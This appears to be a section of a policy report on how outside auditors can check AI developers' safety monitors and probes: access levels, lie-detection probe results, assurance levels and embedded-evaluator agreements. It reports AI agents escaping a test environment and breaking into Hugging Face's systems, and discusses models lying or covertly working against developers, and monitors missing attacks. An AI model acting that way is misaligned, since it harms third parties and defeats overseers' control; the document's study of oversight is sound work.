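Each release also gives a developer a reason to check that its monitors are running at all. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that software bugs could let attacks through even when the classifiers worked, and they recommend testing the whole system. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a much larger gap. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons did not run on conversations between its models and contractors. Neither refitting a probe nor switching to a text monitor would have prevented this missing coverage.

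## What can an outside auditor do without training access?

An outside auditor can check a developer's safety monitor without seeing inside the model, as long as the developer runs the auditor's labelled prompts and honestly returns the monitor's scores. To build its own probe, the auditor needs the model's activations, though those from one layer may be enough. In a November 2026 study of open-weight models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, access to one layer's activations improved lie detection slightly more than a 30-fold increase in examples did. But the probes did much worse on kinds of lie missing from their training data. An auditor has to recheck any finding about a probe when the model changes, which can happen several times a year.

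### Three kinds of training access

"Training access" can mean permission to change the model, to see its training data and records, or to read its activations and train a probe on them. A developer may refuse the first two but allow the third, because training a probe doesn't change the model's weights.

An auditor who can change a model can fine-tune it to stop refusing, then test whether the monitor still catches harmful requests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing versions without safeguards to find the worst case if the safeguards fail.

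Training data can reveal what a developer taught the model. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues in which teams searched a model for a hidden objective. A team with the model's weights and training data found the objective, but a team with only API access (sending prompts and receiving replies) did not. The comparison doesn't show whether the weights or the data made the difference.

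In the next table, each kind of access includes those above it.

| Access | What an auditor can do | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Send labelled prompts, count how many the system blocks, try jailbreaks, run a text monitor | Fitting a probe; settling lies that depend on what the model believes |
| Token probabilities | Run methods such as LADE, or ask the model whether it answered truthfully and compare the probabilities of its two possible replies | Fitting a probe |
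| Activations | Fit, realign or transfer a probe; recompute the developer's own probe scores if it shares the weights | Seeing how the model behaves after further training |
| Fine-tuning rights | Remove refusals, or make updated versions and measure how much accuracy a frozen probe loses | Seeing how the developer trained the original model |

An auditor can revalidate a developer's probe without reading any activations by giving the developer labelled prompts to run through the deployed system. The auditor can then calculate recall and the false-positive rate from a list of the flagged prompts, but needs the probe's score for each prompt to calculate AUROC.

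If the developer reports only which requests the system blocked, the auditor cannot distinguish the monitor's decisions from the model's own refusals. One remedy is to let the auditor switch the safety classifiers on and off, which Brundage and colleagues include even in their least demanding kind of audit.

An auditor who brings a ready-made text monitor also needs some labelled examples. On regulatory cases, Sadhu and colleagues found that Qwen3Guard, with 8 billion parameters, had an F1 of 0.158 at its standard threshold. Resetting the threshold on ten labelled pairs of cases raised its F1 to 0.804.

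If an auditor can read a model's activations, ten pairs of compliant and violating texts can be enough to fit a probe. Sadhu and colleagues used the difference between the two groups' average activations as the probe's weights. On Llama-3.2-1B, this probe reached an AUROC of 0.952 on new cases from the same collection, although choosing the layer and threshold took further labelled examples. When they fitted it to other collections and tested it on one it had not seen, AUROC averaged 0.728, the same as a classifier that used word frequencies. An auditor with few labels therefore needs examples that closely resemble the traffic under review.

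### Measuring the value of access

Goyal, Cen and Ho measured how an audit depends on three resources: access to the model, the number of queries, and the size of the auditor's probe, a proxy for computing power. They trained probes with many combinations of the three and compared their accuracy. Equally accurate combinations show how much of one resource can replace another. For example, if 3,000 queries with text alone did as well as 100 with activations, an auditor could accept extra queries instead when a developer refused to share activations.

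Their only test on language models was lie detection in Mistral-Small-3.1 24B, Gemma-3 27B, Llama-3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B. The transcripts came from Liars' Bench, a public dataset. In each one, a user asks whether a statement is true, and a system prompt tells the model to be truthful or to deceive. A false answer counts as a lie only if the model was told to deceive and normally gets that statement right. The probe reads the question and answer but not the system prompt, and no statement appears in both the training and test data.

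The researchers increased access in steps. The probe first received the text, then eight numbers summarising the token probabilities, and then one hidden layer after another, starting 97% of the way through the network and ending 20% of the way through. The researchers averaged each layer's activations over the reply and compressed them to 256 numbers.

| Transcripts | Hidden layers | AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives |
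|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | None | about 0.73 | 7% |
| 3,000 | None | 0.90 | 30% |
| 100 | One | 0.92 | 37% |
| 3,000 | One | 0.98 | 72% |

The 0.73 is calculated from the study's figure for how much the extra transcripts helped. The recall column is converted from AUROC, assuming normally distributed scores. On average, more data did not fully replace access, and the best result needed both data and access.

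Adding a first hidden layer raised AUROC by an average of 0.13, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A developer that shares one late layer may therefore give an auditor nearly all the benefit of sharing every layer. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger raised AUROC by at most 0.035.

The benefit of full access varied between models. It raised AUROC by 0.21 on Mistral, from 0.78 with text alone, and by 0.08 on Gemma, from 0.91. Mistral was also the exception to the general pattern, because its probe kept improving with deeper layers and enough extra data could make up for having no access to them. If a regulator bases an access rule on one model, the rule could require too much or too little access for another.

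Reading hidden layers might have less of an advantage over a stronger text monitor. The text-only probe had at most 30,000 parameters and worked from a compressed count of the words, so it could not look up whether a statement was true. A large language model could check the answer against facts it learned in pretraining, which would help because every lie in this training set is a false answer. Goyal and colleagues call their scores a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve with the same resources.

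### Lies the auditor has no examples of

The researchers then tested the probes on three other kinds of lie:

- **Denied knowledge.** The model claims not to know an answer when a user states a harmful purpose.
- **A changed choice.** Under similar pressure, the model picks a different answer from the one it gives in neutral conditions.
- **The convincing game.** The model claims the opposite of its established description of itself.

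With every tested layer and 3,000 transcripts, AUROC averaged 0.99 on lies from the training setting and 0.67 on the new kinds. By the same rough conversion, an AUROC of 0.67 means a recall of about 4% at a 1% false-positive rate. On changed choices, the probes scored 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, no better than guessing. The 0.67 average covers different mixtures of lies for different models, because only Llama had data for all three kinds.

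Extra resources often made these results worse. For probes with access to hidden layers, more transcripts lowered AUROC on new lies by an average of 0.015 to 0.028, and the decline began after about 560 transcripts. On changed choices, the probes did best with token probabilities alone, and adding activations lowered their accuracy. Larger probes helped slightly, by 0.030 on average.

Goyal and colleagues suggest that the activations partly reflect the instruction to deceive. A probe can learn to detect that instruction, which is absent when a model lies for another reason. The results on Llama fit this explanation, since the probe's performance dropped least on the convincing game, where the system prompt can also include an instruction to lie.

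An auditor looking for an unknown kind of deception has a harder task, because it has no examples to train on. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, describes the same difficulty with evaluations in general, saying it is hard to make sure that results reveal much beyond the settings tested.

### Faked results and simple averages

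The study's other two experiments used small artificial classifiers with five inputs, so they illustrate principles but don't provide estimates for language models. In the first, a dishonest developer received one query but returned the model's response to a different one. An auditor who saw only the final prediction could not detect this with any amount of data or computing power, and AUROC stayed at about 0.50, which is chance.

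The raw score behind the prediction raised AUROC by 0.08, and the last hidden layer added 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first added another 0.05, plausibly because it keeps input details that later layers lose. More queries helped only up to about 100 per model.

The second experiment estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. More access reduced the estimate's error by only 0.01 to 0.03. Larger probes reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was large enough to use them. The gap depends on the model's outputs, which an auditor can see without special access.

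A monitor's recall and false-positive rate are also averages of outputs. By the same reasoning, an auditor checking them should ask for more test prompts before access to hidden layers. But the auditor could not tell from outputs alone whether the developer had run the prompts honestly.

### Sharing distances instead of activations

Portable probes are another possible compromise. Bakker and Louizos describe a restricted setting in which someone develops a probe on an accessible model and public data, then applies it locally to a private model, so the owner never has to share the model or its data. An auditor could send its anchors and probe to the developer and receive the scores.

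A variation, which Bakker and Louizos do not test, would keep the probe with the auditor. It is an inference from how anchored probes work, since they need only the angles between a prompt and the anchors:

1. The auditor trains an anchored probe on open-weight models and sends the anchors and some test prompts to the developer.
2. The developer runs both through the private model, calculates the angles and returns them.
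3. The auditor applies the frozen probe to the angles and compares its scores with the labels.

The developer would return one angle per anchor for each prompt and keep the activations private. An auditor who had the angle between every pair of texts could still work out how all the activation vectors point relative to one another, and would lack only their lengths and the model's own axes. A developer worried about imitation might limit how many texts an auditor can submit.

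The auditor would also have to trust the angles it is given, though it could partly check them. If a prompt is 20° from one anchor, and that anchor is 30° from a second, the prompt must be between 10° and 50° from the second. The auditor could reject angles that break this rule, but angles from a different model would pass because they would be just as consistent with one another.

Even if the developer reported the angles honestly, they would not show that the probe works on the private model, so the auditor would still need labelled examples. For a probe that evaluates answers, the developer would also have to share the text of the answers so that the auditor could label them.

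If the developer already has a probe for the property, it can return that probe's scores, which is simpler than returning angles. This requires the same trust, reveals one number per prompt and avoids any loss from transfer. Returning angles makes more sense when the auditor wants to look for something the developer does not monitor, or wants to keep the details of its own probe private.

### The debate over access

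Goyal and colleagues trace the argument to two papers from 2024. Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access, where an auditor can only send inputs and observe outputs, is insufficient for a rigorous audit. Cen and Alur treated black-box access as a necessary minimum. Others argue that the right level of access depends on the question, and the differences between the three experiments support that view.

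In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that link how much access auditors have to how much confidence an audit can provide. Grey-box access gives a partial view of a model's internals, and white-box access gives a full view.

| Level | Length | Main access to the model | Estimated cost | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | API access to several versions, token probabilities, written reasoning, switches for safety classifiers | $300,000–$600,000 | Possible now |
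| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access, samples of training logs, power to remove all safeguards | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, training data, continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, inspection of hardware and deployments | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

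They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They call the cost estimates very uncertain.

An auditor at AAL-1 could measure a monitor's recall and false-positive rate, but would largely have to trust the company's account of how it set up the system. An AAL-2 auditor would check that the tested model matches the deployed one, which would also partly address the problem of trusting returned scores. The lie-detection results suggest that for a probe aimed at familiar lies, access to one late layer could provide much of the benefit of white-box access. Auditors would still need training records and staff interviews for other purposes.

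Developers have reasons to limit access. Goyal and colleagues note that outsiders have used even ordinary API access to extract training data, imitate models and work out some of their hidden characteristics. Auditors who work inside a company could also carry information to a competitor.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on company premises, use monitored devices and sign nondisclosure agreements. Technical protections are less mature. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested software that lets an auditor and a developer run an evaluation without showing each other their private material, but only on small systems outside production.

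### What developers agreed to in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. Later that month, executives of six companies signed a White House document that included a voluntary pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator.

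Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish on October 5, according to two people familiar with the negotiations. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but was not seeking approval over full reports.

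Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, whose staff work inside the company it evaluates. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes their tasks, and two of the organisations have published their own terms.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms relevant to monitoring |
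|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with access to monitoring systems and flagged behaviour |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Access to checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with access to written reasoning and saved transcripts |
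| Goodfire | Model internals during training | Work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's task includes finding failures that OpenAI's monitors missed. OpenAI also said that METR had recently stress-tested these monitors, and that the two had preliminarily agreed to a broader test if they could settle its scope. That test could come closest to a direct outside audit of a frontier developer's monitors.

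The agreements limit what the public will learn. Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI, but it will publish which requests OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions. It accepts no payment for the pilot, and the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its complete findings.

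Apollo has a similar right to explain the limits on its work, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls an essential part of the agreement. That right at least lets readers distinguish a test that found nothing from one that OpenAI did not allow.

Critics interviewed for Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the programme falls well short of Altman's promise. For example, none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, and Apollo has to involve OpenAI before talking substantively with employees not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

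### The Hugging Face review

Outside researchers faced tight limits in an earlier investigation. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers, two of them from METR, investigated at OpenAI's offices. They initially had two days on site, then returned twice for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

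Goyal and colleagues also report that the researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

The researchers had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They warned in their report that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three researchers, later wrote that the agents' analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

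The investigation therefore had plenty of data but very little access or time. Without access to the model, the researchers could not repeat a task with one detail changed to see what had caused the behaviour. An auditor in that position could still run a text monitor on saved transcripts. To test a probe, the auditor would need either saved activations or the developer to run the transcripts through the model again.

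The incident did not trigger mandatory reporting under SB 53, a California law on frontier AI. Goyal and colleagues explain that the law requires reports only of narrowly defined incidents involving death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. Other laws require audits or related assessments of some AI systems. Goyal and colleagues cite laws covering hiring tools in New York City, companion chatbots in California and digital services in the European Union. The FRONTIER Act, a US bill introduced in July 2026, would extend audit requirements to frontier AI companies.

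The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI specifies when developers need independent assessments (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*). How well such a requirement works for monitors depends partly on what happens when the developer replaces the model after the assessment.

### How long an audit stays valid

Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. One cause is configuration drift, which includes small changes around a model, such as a relaxed filter threshold or a different safety classifier. They propose that every finding come with a list of its assumptions and expire automatically when one of them no longer holds.

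Applied to monitors, the results in earlier sections suggest different conditions for different findings:

| Finding | Changes that should trigger a recheck |
|---|---|
| A probe ranks harmful requests above harmless ones | Fine-tuning, a new model or a refitted probe; a spot check after quantization |
| A probe flags 1% of harmless requests | Any of those changes, a new threshold or a change in traffic |
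| A text monitor catches 80% of harmful requests | A new monitor, prompt or threshold, or new methods of attack |
| A text monitor catches 80% of harmful answers | Any of those changes, or a new model that writes the answers |

If a regulator let a developer reuse an earlier model's evaluation, the third finding would be the safest to carry over, because users write the requests no matter which model receives them. The second finding would be the riskiest, since Shire and Kim found that updates often change this rate.

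Fixing a safeguard can also put an audit out of date. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert testing. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final configuration, so its independent evidence applied to safeguards that OpenAI had since changed.

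Auditors who test only the final version can also miss problems that appear earlier in development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier. Developers also use models internally before release, so auditors may need to check a monitor before the public version exists.

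Brundage and colleagues propose more frequent checks for things that change faster. Auditors would review slow-changing matters, such as governance, once or twice a year. A new release or further training would trigger a separate review, and automated checks would run continuously on settings that can change at any time.

Full audits are too slow and expensive to repeat for every model. If a company released about five models a year, as estimated earlier for Anthropic, a finding tied to one model would last around ten weeks. An assessment as long as Transluce's would take more than half of that time, and one as long as Apollo's would take more than all of it. Five AAL-1 audits a year would cost $1.5 million to $3 million by the January estimates.

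A check of the monitor alone could be much smaller. An auditor could keep a private set of about 1,000 harmless and 100 harmful prompts, have the developer run it at each release, and compare the flag rates with earlier results. But the developer could see the prompts during a run and tune the monitor to them. Brundage and colleagues recommend secure test environments that prevent a company from observing or influencing the tests. Without such an environment, the auditor would need to write new prompts for each release.
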